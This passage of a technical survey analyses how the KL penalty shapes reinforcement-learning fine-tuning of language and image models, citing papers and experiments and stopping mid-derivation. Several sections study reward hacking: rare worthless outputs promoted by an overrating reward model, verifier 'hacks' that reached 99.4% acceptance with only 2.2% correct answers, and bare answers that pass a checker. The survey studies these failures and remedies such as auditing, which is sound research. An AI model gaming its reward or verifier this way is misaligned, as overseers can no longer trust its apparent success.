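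The same β also affects different questions differently. At β = 0.1, the best achievable success rate is 99.96% on a question where the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, but only 2.2% on one where it succeeds once in a million attempts. Dymetman makes the same point about models. To reach 90% success, β must be 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Instead of fixing β, one can choose a target success rate, estimate the reference model's rate from samples, and calculate β from the two.

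GRPO shifts these thresholds, because it divides the reward by its standard deviation but leaves the penalty alone. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequence for a policy optimised fully in round after round. If its success rate $p$ settles, it satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

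apart from a small constant that keeps the square root above zero. The reward gap of 1 has become $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is never less than 2. For the 1-in-1,000 problem at β = 1, the lowest solution is about 6%, compared with 0.27% for raw rewards. At β = 0.2, nothing short of practically certain success solves the equation. Mroueh also proves that the settled rate always exceeds the reference model's rate, as long as that rate is not zero. All this assumes that each group is large enough to measure $p$ accurately, and for rare successes real groups are much too small.

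### The optimum and the path to it

With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04 and raw rewards, the optimal policy would fail the problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts only about once in 72 million. But a group of 16 samples from the reference model contains a correct answer just 1.6% of the time, so training would need 63 groups on average to produce one. A run that visits each question a few times will probably never sample a correct answer to this one.

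*ExTra* (2026) proves that when every attempt in a group fails, only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient. At the start of training the penalty's gradient is also zero, because the policy and the reference model are identical, but this changes as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose that training on other questions has raised the success rate on a given question to 1 in 200. About 92% of groups of 16 attempts at that question will still contain no success, and the update from those groups will only pull the policy back towards the reference model.

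That pull is weak at β = 0.04. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of success under the policy and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the log-odds under the reference model. For raw rewards and reverse KL, the expected gradient with respect to $\ell$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[1-\beta\,(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

The 1 in the brackets comes from the reward and the rest from the penalty. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 shifts the log-odds by 1.61. The penalty therefore cancels 6% of the reward's average pull at β = 0.04 and 81% at β = 0.5. The penalty is the obstacle at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.04 the main obstacle is sampling, so reducing β further would do little to help the policy find its first success.

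In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) analyse the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to allow for how the parameters affect the probabilities. In their model, which has one adjustable score (logit) per answer, each step with an exact gradient closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum, however rare the correct answer is. When the gradient is estimated from samples, the method has to divide each reward by the probability of the sampled answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, its reward is multiplied by 1,000 when it is sampled, and all other samples give no reward signal. The estimate is correct on average, but individual updates are extremely noisy.

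Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, work out what GRPO does to an answer that the group happens to miss. They too give each possible answer $b$ its own logit $h_b$. For a learning rate $\eta$, one update changes it by

$$\Delta h_b=\eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[b\text{ sampled}]\,A_b-C\,\pi_b\big),\qquad C=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group}}A_i$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages always sum to zero and $C$ vanishes. The update raises the logits of sampled correct answers, lowers those of sampled wrong ones, and leaves those of unsampled answers unchanged. In a real network all answers share parameters, so an update can still change the logit of an unsampled answer that resembles the sampled ones, but that change doesn't depend on whether the unsampled answer is correct. The result concerns only the reward term, so removing the KL penalty would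 not change it.

To test the idea, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH collection of competition problems, with eight answers per group. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 from 63.4% to 76.5%, while pass@256 fell from 96.3% to 95.0%. The model became much more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not solve a wider range of them. When they divided the advantages of correct answers by ten, $C$ became negative, which raises the logits of unsampled answers. Pass@256 then stayed level with the original model's, but training could become unstable. A version that varies the reduction during training, and also shifts weight from easy to hard questions, reached a pass@256 of 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 46.7% for GRPO. However, the formula makes the boost proportional to an answer's current probability, so an answer with a one-in-a-million probability gets almost no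 direct boost.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as competition between a few kinds of answer and shows that no amount of training on samples can help when the success rate is exactly zero. Mroueh saw a similar result on grade-school maths. With β at 0.1, GRPO raised a small Qwen model's average success rate on test questions from 21% to 37.5%, but the rate barely changed on questions that the original model never solved in 50 attempts.

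### A discovery and an exploit with the same numbers

So far, a higher reward has meant a better answer. In the next example, an ordinary good answer to a prompt has a reference probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1. A rare output has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1.5, and everything else earns 0. The ordinary answer's log-probability under the reference model is higher by log(300,000), or 12.6, while the rare output's higher reward offsets 0.5/β of that gap. The offset equals the gap at β = 0.5/12.6, just under 0.04.

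| β | Share of the rare output at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.04 | 47% |
| 0.03 | 98% |

The rare output might be a better method of proof that the reference model almost never tries, or it might be a string of text that is worthless to a reader but that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The formula uses only the reference probability and the reward, which are the same in both cases, so no single value of β can suppress the exploit without also suppressing the discovery. A β of 0.05 keeps both rare, while a β of 0.03 promotes either one until it displaces the ordinary answer.

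If the discovery and the exploit are both possible for the same prompt and have the same reward, β doesn't change their relative likelihood. They stay equally likely if they start that way, and an exploit that starts out ten times as common as the discovery stays ten times as common. If the two start out equally likely but the exploit scores 0.1 higher, it becomes $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely as the discovery, which is 1.6 times at β = 0.2 and 12 times at β = 0.04. Lowering β to find discoveries therefore also magnifies the effect of small scoring errors.

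Hard problems with verifiable rewards raise the same difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which each run trained on a single problem. Training on easy or medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on a separate test. Of the problems the model had failed in all eight initial attempts, some helped, but many sharply reduced accuracy. The rare rewarded answers to these problems were often shortcuts. For one geometry problem, the model printed the correct number with no reasoning, and the verifier accepted it. In the paper's example runs, the hard problem reached a high reward only with a much larger KL divergence than the easy and medium ones.

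A stronger penalty would have discouraged that shortcut, but it would also have discouraged a valid solution. A valid solution to a problem this hard would also be rare at first, so making it common would require a large divergence too. Distinguishing it from the shortcut requires information about the answer itself, or at least about how reliable its reward is.

### When the verifier is often wrong

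Rad and colleagues study a verifier that makes random mistakes. It accepts a correct answer with probability TPR, the true positive rate, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false positive rate. They find that the direction of learning depends only on the sign of $J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise only slows learning. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

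They tested this on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B and no KL penalty. The original model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt. After two passes through the training data, it solved 20.8% with a perfect verifier (J = 1), 13.4% with a useless one (J = 0) and 0.16% at J = −0.1. The type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers and 14.6% with one that accepted 70% of wrong answers.

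With a penalty, Rad and colleagues derive a stable balance in place of total collapse. The balance is better than the reference model if J is positive and worse if J is negative. The log-odds rule gives a sense of the sizes. On average, a correct answer earns J more than a wrong one, so the log-odds of success shift by J/β. Treating every problem as having the original 12.8% success rate gives these optima:

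| β | Misleading verifier (J = −0.1) | Noisy but useful verifier (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 99.6% |

The stronger penalty prevents most of the damage from the misleading verifier, but also more than half of the possible gain from the useful one. No penalty strength can make a misleading verifier useful.

Random mistakes are also less harmful than systematic ones. A verifier can have a high J overall and still accept one kind of wrong answer every time. Training can then push the policy toward those answers, which count as fully correct in the log-odds rule.

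### What a limit on divergence guarantees

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers such systematic errors. Its verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, called hacks. A KL penalty does give a guarantee about the probability of hacks, which can be derived in two steps.

Exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalised objective. Starting from the reference model, β times the divergence therefore cannot exceed the gain in the share of answers that the verifier accepts. If that share starts at $p_0$, it can rise by at most $1-p_0$, which gives

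$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{1-p_0}{\beta}$$

Pinsker's inequality then turns the divergence into a limit on how far the probability of hacks, $p_H$, can move from its value under the reference model:

$$|p_H-p_{H,\mathrm{ref}}|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

At ordinary coefficients, this guarantee rules nothing out. If the verifier accepts half of the reference model's answers and β is 0.04, the divergence can be as large as 12.5 nats, and the inequality allows a change of 2.5 in a quantity that cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a rise of no more than ten percentage points, β would have to be at least 25. At β = 25, the optimal policy would raise a prompt's acceptance rate from 50% to only 51%, so the guarantee would prevent nearly all of the learning.

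A measured divergence gives a more useful limit when hacks start out rare. Pooling outputs into two classes, hacks and everything else, cannot increase the KL divergence. So if hacks start at one in a million outputs, the policy must diverge by at least 6.2 nats to raise them to one half, and a policy measured at 1 nat can produce them at most 9.5% of the time. The same limit applies to a genuine discovery that starts out equally rare.

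Neither limit determines which way the probabilities move. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the right direction from the training record alone, even if the record includes every sample, verdict, probability and gradient. If the correct answers and the hacks swapped places, the verifier would accept the same outputs and the record would be identical. Any update that made hacks less likely before the swap would therefore make correct answers less likely after it. The proof also covers a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the reference model. A method can still succeed on a particular task. If hacks are much rarer than correct answers under the reference model, for example, the penalty favours the correct answers.

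In their language-model experiment, neither correct answers nor hacks had a head start. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a digit-replacement task, using demonstrations that were 30% correct, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with only those two digits correct. Under the log-odds rule, correct answers and hacks that start out equally common and earn the same reward should remain equally common at every β. But after 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, while only 2.2% were correct.

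The path was much worse than the optimum because the two kinds of answer share parameters. According to Moya and colleagues, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour hacks even more, and the pressure towards hacks tends to increase as their share grows. Their remedy adds outside information. They audit accepted answers to check whether they are really correct, then apply a correction that makes exposed hacks less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

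## Measured effects of strong, weak and absent penalties

The formulas for a fixed β describe where training would end up, but real runs often end somewhere else. A clean test of the penalty changes only β and keeps the model, data and reward the same. There are too few such tests to justify how confident the advice about β tends to be. Developers often drop the penalty and change the clipping rule, the sampling and the loss in the same recipe, so nobody can tell which change produced the gain.

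### Learned rewards: the overoptimisation curve

Later work on learned rewards builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge outputs at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3-style policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

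The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The slope is zero at $\log d=a/b-1$, which is the peak, and the score returns to its starting value at $\log d=a/b$. By this formula, a policy has lost everything it gained once $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak, or once the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger proxies and more labelled data gave better gold scores. Policy size mattered less than one might expect: a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

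Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, but in one set they varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. A penalised run settled at a smaller divergence, with the same gold score that an unpenalised run had at that point. The penalty therefore had the same effect on true quality as early stopping, with no measurable further benefit.

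The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This is expected, because the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. The extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was wider with the penalty than without it. A penalty does have a practical advantage over early stopping, because it slows the run without requiring measurements of true quality during training. But β still has to be chosen, and a poor choice stops the run before or after gold reward peaks.

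Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO's trust region slows drift from the initial policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that explicit and implicit regularisation may be interchangeable as long as training includes some of either, but adds that the higher proxy scores show that penalised training learns a different policy.

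The curve also appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the typical error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimisation.

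All of this applies to reward models with moderate errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularisation does not mitigate "heavy-tailed reward misspecification", meaning errors that are occasionally enormous. Under the log-odds rule, the penalty on an output grows with the logarithm of its rarity, so if the reward's errors grow faster than that, some sufficiently rare output is worth promoting at any β. Suppose the reference model produces a worthless text once in a billion samples and the policy raises this to once in a thousand. The divergence is only 0.013 nats. If the reward model overrates that text by 1,000 standard deviations, the average reward rises by a full standard deviation, while 99.9% of outputs are as good as before.

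### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

A verifiable reward of 1 or 0 cannot be wrong by that much, which is one reason to think that reasoning models need less restraint. *DAPO* (2025) adds a different reason, which is that ordinary alignment training is supposed to stay close to the initial model, but a model learning long chains of reasoning "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so the restriction is "not necessary". The paper cites no comparison run for this argument. Its recipe also changed the clipping range, the sampling of prompts and the averaging of the loss, so its results do not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

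People have also concluded more from this argument than it supports. If successful training involves a lot of drift, a strong penalty would hinder training, but some of the drift could still be useless, and a weak penalty could still be harmless.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, gives a better reason for removing the penalty. The penalty helps to keep a policy within the range where a reward model's scores are valid, and a program that checks a final answer is not limited to such a range. Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation. This paper too supports setting β to zero with an argument rather than an experiment, and Dr. GRPO itself changes how the loss and the advantage are normalised.

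Later papers have tended to cite DAPO's removal of the KL penalty as if it were a finding. *Learning When to Think*, which trains a model to choose how long to reason, credits DAPO with observing that the penalty is counterproductive, but DAPO's section on removing it claims only that it is unnecessary. *Learning When to Think* also has its own reason for setting β to zero, which is that its model has to learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early. The reference model rarely does either, so a penalty would discourage both.

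*PrAg-PO* (2026), which introduces a method that trains on varied prompt templates, also compares long runs of ordinary GRPO with different KL coefficients. Because the algorithm is the same in each run, the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. The largest coefficient, 0.04, delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy. *ARMOR* (2026) resumed training from the best checkpoint under several coefficients and likewise concluded that reverse KL was not enough to keep training both stable and improving. *F-GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty by default but tunes it as a control, trying coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. The smaller, a fortieth of the 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath, did better.

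Two sets of runs described earlier are also relevant to removing the penalty. In Shah and colleagues' runs, weaker penalties did better. In the FRPO experiments, by contrast, the ordinary loss penalty greatly improved the 4-billion-parameter model's AIME results but slightly worsened the 30-billion-parameter model's, although the method and kind of data were the same. There is a good case against a strong penalty in mathematical reasoning, but the case against using any penalty varies with the model and the task. The recipes alone do not show this variation.

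### What developers do in 2026

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends largely on the kind of reward. For training on human preferences, Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular regulariser, present in most implementations as of 2026. Several developers, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it for reasoning and agent tasks.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the technical report on the open-weight model it released in December 2025, DeepSeek kept the penalty in GRPO but varied its strength by domain. It found that some domains, including mathematics, did better with a weak penalty or none. It also used the weighted form of k3, which corrects the gradient.

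Varying β by domain is more informative than using a single value because the domains differ in how reliable their rewards are. A checker can reliably mark a maths answer right or wrong however far the model drifts, but open-ended writing needs a learned reward, which the policy can exploit. If one model trains on both with the same β, a value low enough for maths leaves the writing reward open to exploitation. However, DeepSeek's report describes what worked in one large training programme, which introduced the variation in β together with the corrected estimator and several other stabilising changes.

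### Where a small penalty still helps

The clearest gain from a small penalty comes from image generation. In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned flow-matching models under a new trust region, which blocks an update if the policy has already moved too far from the previous policy and the update would move it further. In one experiment on FLUX.2, an image generator with 9 billion parameters, they kept this rule and varied the separate penalty for moving away from the original model.

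The policy learned from four rewards at once. GenEval2 tests whether a picture contains the objects and relations in the prompt, CLIP measures how well picture and text match, and PickScore and HPSv2 predict which pictures people would prefer. Without the penalty, the policy exploited the two preference scores early in training. With β at 0.001, this early exploitation was weaker, the final GenEval2 score was higher, and no other reward ended lower.

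So a penalty can raise the final reward, which the formula for the optimum does not predict. When there are several rewards, the one that is easiest to exploit dominates the early updates, and restraining it lets the others influence training. The experiment varies only β, but it covers one model and one combination of rewards, and Ping and colleagues present the result as training curves without final values. The value 0.001 also does not carry over to text, because the divergences in this experiment are at most a few thousandths of a nat per denoising step, so the same coefficient would restrain a text model by a different amount.

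Verma's (2026) guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* describes a failure in language models called reference drift. The task reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, but divergence from the reference model grows without limit and results on a separate evaluation get worse, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma blames a KL coefficient that is too small and recommends at least 0.001. A related failure appears earlier, between steps 50 and 150, when the penalty is weak and the reward includes points for length, keywords or format. The model learns to earn those points with repetitive nonsense. For this case, Verma recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005.

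These figures are rules of thumb from work on one or a few GPUs, and the symptoms do not identify the cause. For example, a reward with a loophole produces rising reward, rising divergence and falling quality at any small β, and repairing the reward would fix all three. The catalogue does establish that drift can be harmful even when rewards are verifiable. This is a good reason to plot the divergence even when β is zero, which requires keeping a reference model in memory but can reveal drift that the reward curve does not show.

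Verma also reports that when every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty drove the updates, the model collapsed to 256 tokens of garbage. Verma attributes this to the optimiser minimising the KL term. That cannot be the explanation if the penalty was accurate, because an accurate penalty is lowest when the model matches the reference model. A noisy or wrongly placed KL estimate, such as k1 in the loss, could cause the collapse.

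### A penalty against the wrong reward

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Look*, show that a penalty can do little when the reward does not match the task. Their agent starts in a simulated building and receives a picture taken from another position. It has to move, turn and tilt its camera to match the picture's exact position and direction, then declare that it has arrived. People succeed on 93% of tasks.

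Li and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate a route planner, with written reasoning before each action. The trained model succeeded on 24.8% of 500 test tasks. They then applied GRPO to single steps taken from the planner's routes. An answer in the wrong format earned 0, a valid action that differed from the planner's earned 0.1, and the planner's own action earned 1. The loss included a KL penalty, computed with the k3 estimator, that used the imitation-trained model as the reference.

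| Model | Success | Share of stops in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| After GRPO, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| After GRPO, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

The stronger penalty preserved more of the original ability, but the model was still much worse than before. Li and colleagues report no closed-loop result for β = 0, so the total damage the penalty prevented is unknown. The two coefficients can be compared directly, and the gap of 28 tasks in 500 is larger than the choice of test tasks would normally produce by chance.

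The problem was that the reward measured agreement with the planner on individual actions. At β = 0.01 the model matched the planner's action 72% of the time, but if errors were independent, it would match the planner throughout a ten-action route only about 4% of the time. A mistake also takes the agent to places the planner never visited, where the training had given it no practice. Some of the actions counted as mistakes would have been good moves, since there is often more than one short route to the same place.

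In a case like this, a larger β helps only by preventing learning. As β grows, success approaches the starting model's 24.8% from below, so no value of β does better than skipping the training. Li and colleagues got better results with a different reward. They let the agent complete whole episodes and rewarded it for getting closer to the target and for stopping in the right place. With β again at 0.01, a stronger starting model improved from 50.8% to 51.4%. Most of the gain came on longer routes between rooms, where success on one group of tasks rose from 27.2% to 34.4%. That run also used a learning rate ten times lower and let the model see its earlier views, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone, but a penalty of the same nominal strength did not prevent improvement.

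### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the reward does not measure. The KL penalty can limit it only indirectly, because training computes the divergence on the training prompts alone. If a model is trained on mathematics, getting worse at translation does not directly increase the penalty. Any protection for translation must come from the weights it shares with mathematics.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) directly tests the penalty with a learned reward. It compares PPO at KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with a much simpler remedy, averaging the weights of the models from before and after training. Larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat. Averaging gave a far better trade-off between reward gained and abilities lost, even though it needs no reference model during training and no choice of β beforehand.

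In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed an explanation for why reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting. They found that it preserved more of a model's old abilities than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had diverged from the original model's. They attributed the difference between the methods to sampling. A policy that learns from its own outputs reinforces solutions it already produces, which tend to be close to where it started, while supervised examples can move it arbitrarily far away. On this account, the training method itself provides much of the protection that people credit to the penalty.

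The image experiments by Ping and colleagues fit that pattern. They trained FLUX.2 on GenEval2 alone, using three methods that sample images the same way but have different trust regions, then scored the models on unrelated prompts.

| Method | Divergence (thousandths of a nat) | GenEval2 | PickScore, unrelated prompts | HPSv2, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
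| Flow-DPPO | 0.17 | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.77 | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 |
| GRPO-Guard | 1.07 | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 |

All three learned the task about equally well, but only the model that drifted furthest ended up worse than the original on other prompts. The order was the same for PickScore on a second generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, although the methods did not learn that task equally well. A more accurate trust region apparently reduces unnecessary movement, though it does not limit the total drift. Gao and colleagues noticed the same indirect effect in PPO.

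Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the intuition into theorems about a simplified model. There are two kinds of behaviour, old and new, and the learner gives the old kind a share $w$ of its outputs. If the two never overlap and the learner already represents each correctly, training on new examples alone minimises

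$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new},\text{learner})=\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

This is smallest at $w=0$. The old behaviour vanishes even though the learner knows it perfectly, because examples of the new one give no reason to spend probability on anything else. If training instead minimises reverse KL to a target in which the old behaviour has a share $\alpha$, the objective becomes

$$w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha}$$

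and the minimum is at $w=\alpha$, so the old behaviour survives.

They also consider a subtler loss, in which the old behaviour keeps its share but changes form. Under reverse KL, an old behaviour that is already correct moves only because the learner sometimes confuses an old output with a new one. For two bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, the bound on that confusion shrinks as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between them in standard deviations. The factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Learning a new task should therefore disturb old skills little if it resembles none of them, but the risk is greater if it is closely related to one.

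The reassuring half of this theory depends on a target that contains the old behaviour. In penalised reinforcement learning, the old behaviour's share of the target is set indirectly, through β. Suppose the reference model shows the old behaviour in 99% of its outputs to some prompt, and only the new behaviour earns the reward of 1. At the optimum for β = 0.2, the old behaviour still has a share of 40%. At β = 0.1, it has less than half a percent. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a similar result for TTT-Discover, a recent method whose objective strongly favours the highest-reward outputs. It keeps the old behaviour if its KL penalty is strong enough and loses it otherwise. The coefficients commonly used for reasoning are far too small to preserve an unrewarded behaviour on the training prompts. If models trained with them retain their other abilities, the mechanism described in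 *RL's Razor* is a more likely explanation than the penalty.

### New solutions or likelier ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) started a long argument about a separate question, whether reinforcement learning discovers new solutions. It compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made known solutions more likely without adding new ones.

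Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. In a hypothetical example, the original model solves each of ten problems on 2% of attempts. After training, it solves eight of them on half of its attempts and never solves the other two. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 80%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k credits a correct final answer however the model reached it, and that with hundreds of attempts a weak model will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models kept an advantage. Another reply is that the runs were too short. ProRL, which used much longer training with a KL penalty and periodic reference resets, reported solutions to tasks that the original model failed at every attempt. This is evidence that training can discover new solutions, but it is little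 evidence of which change was responsible, because ProRL changed the duration, the tasks and the treatment of the reference model together.

The KL penalty matters less to this dispute than it may appear to. With a correct verifier, the optimum under any positive β beats the reference model on every problem the reference can sometimes solve, so a fall in pass@256 must come from the path training takes. The remedy that Yu and colleagues found changes only the advantages, which also suggests that the reward term causes the fall.

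Reverse KL also does little to preserve a rare solution. If the reference model solves a problem on 2% of attempts and the policy stops producing that solution but keeps its other outputs in the same proportions, the divergence is −log(0.98), or 0.02 nats. At β = 0.04, this subtracts 0.0008 from a reward that runs from 0 to 1. β would have to be very large to preserve the rare solutions that count towards pass@256, and a much smaller β would already stop the policy from making any rare answer common.

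## Changing the coefficient or the reference during training

A fixed coefficient β has to suit the whole training run, even though the divergence it multiplies starts at zero and grows. Some developers therefore adjust β during training, while others keep it fixed and replace the reference model with a more recent copy of the policy.

### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the divergence and let a simple controller adjust β:

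$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their sentiment experiments, and β is 0.1. If the measured divergence is 10 nats, the policy is 25% over target. The clip reduces this to 20%, and β rises by 2% to 0.102. A reading of 6 nats would lower β to 0.098, and a reading of 8.4 nats would raise it only to 0.1005. Because no update changes β by more than 2%, one noisy reading has little effect, but doubling β takes 35 updates.

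That slowness matters at the start, when the divergence is zero and β falls by 2% per update. If the policy takes 100 updates to approach the target, β will have dropped to 13% of its initial value, and the policy will probably overshoot before β recovers.

β settles only where the divergence matches the target, so the developer chooses a KL budget instead of a coefficient, and a budget is easier to interpret. On a single prompt, 8 nats is enough to make an output near-certain if the reference model produces it once in 3,000 samples. Doubling every reward would change the optimum for a fixed β but not for a fixed budget. However, the budget per token depends on the length of the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations were 24 tokens long, so 8 nats came to a third of a nat per token. Over 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the same budget is a thousandth of a nat per token.

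The controller is an approximate way of solving a constrained problem, which is to maximise the average reward while keeping the divergence at or below a budget κ. The standard method combines the two into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\kappa\big)$$

For a given β, the term βκ is a constant, so the best policy is the same as for the ordinary penalised objective. The coefficient β is now a Lagrange multiplier, which the method raises when the policy exceeds the KL budget and lowers when the policy is under it. At the solution, β equals the rate at which the achievable reward rises per nat of extra budget. For the earlier problem, which the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a budget of 2.74 nats allows a 50% success rate with β at 0.145, so another tenth of a nat would add about 1.4 percentage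 points.

Each β therefore has a budget with the same optimum, and a controller cannot reach any final policy that a well-chosen fixed β could not. It also cannot distinguish a discovery from an exploit, since both use the same number of nats. Too large a budget can do harm. On the same problem, the optimum never diverges by more than 6.91 nats, so a target of 8 would drive β towards zero, and the remaining divergence could come only from drift that does not improve reward.

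An annealing schedule changes β according to a plan fixed in advance, usually lowering it over time. It needs no target divergence, and it keeps the policy close to the reference early on while allowing larger changes later. But it cannot react if the divergence suddenly rises.

### Rescaling the divergence in Carve3D

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Carve3D*, fine-tuned an image model that draws four views of an object. To compute the reward, a program reconstructed a 3D object from the views, rendered it from the same four positions and compared the results with the original views. The KL divergence inevitably rose during training, which made it hard to find one coefficient for the whole run.

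Their solution was to normalise the divergence as well as the reward. For each prompt, they tracked the mean and standard deviation of the divergence, and converted each sample's divergence into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. The update then used

$$\alpha\,A_{\mathrm{reward}}-\beta\,A_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where both terms are normalised. Three samples with divergences of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 receive the same penalties as three with divergences of 1, 2 and 3, so β has a similar influence early and late.

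The drawback is that a normalised penalty doesn't strengthen as the policy moves away from the reference, so it may never balance the reward and stop the drift, as an ordinary KL penalty eventually does. Xie and colleagues also stopped training when the divergence reached a threshold, which they chose by inspecting the images. In one example, the image of a pug at epoch 30, when the divergence was high, was missing the dog's body. The images from epochs 15 and 45, when the divergence was lower, matched the prompt better.

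On new prompts, the fine-tuned model's inconsistency score was 0.061, compared with 0.089 for the original. Ten times as much supervised training reduced the original's score only to 0.069. In a study with 15 participants, 68% preferred the fine-tuned model for 3D consistency, while opinion was evenly split on which model followed the prompts better. The fine-tuned model was trained with both the normalised penalty and the early stop, so these results do not show the effect of either alone.

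### Repeated resets and their optimum

A reference reset copies the current policy into the reference model. The divergence drops to zero, and the penalty starts again from there. If the policy reaches its optimum in every stage (the training between one reset and the next), each stage applies the same exponential weighting to the result of the last:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad\dots,\qquad \pi_n\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{nr/\beta}$$

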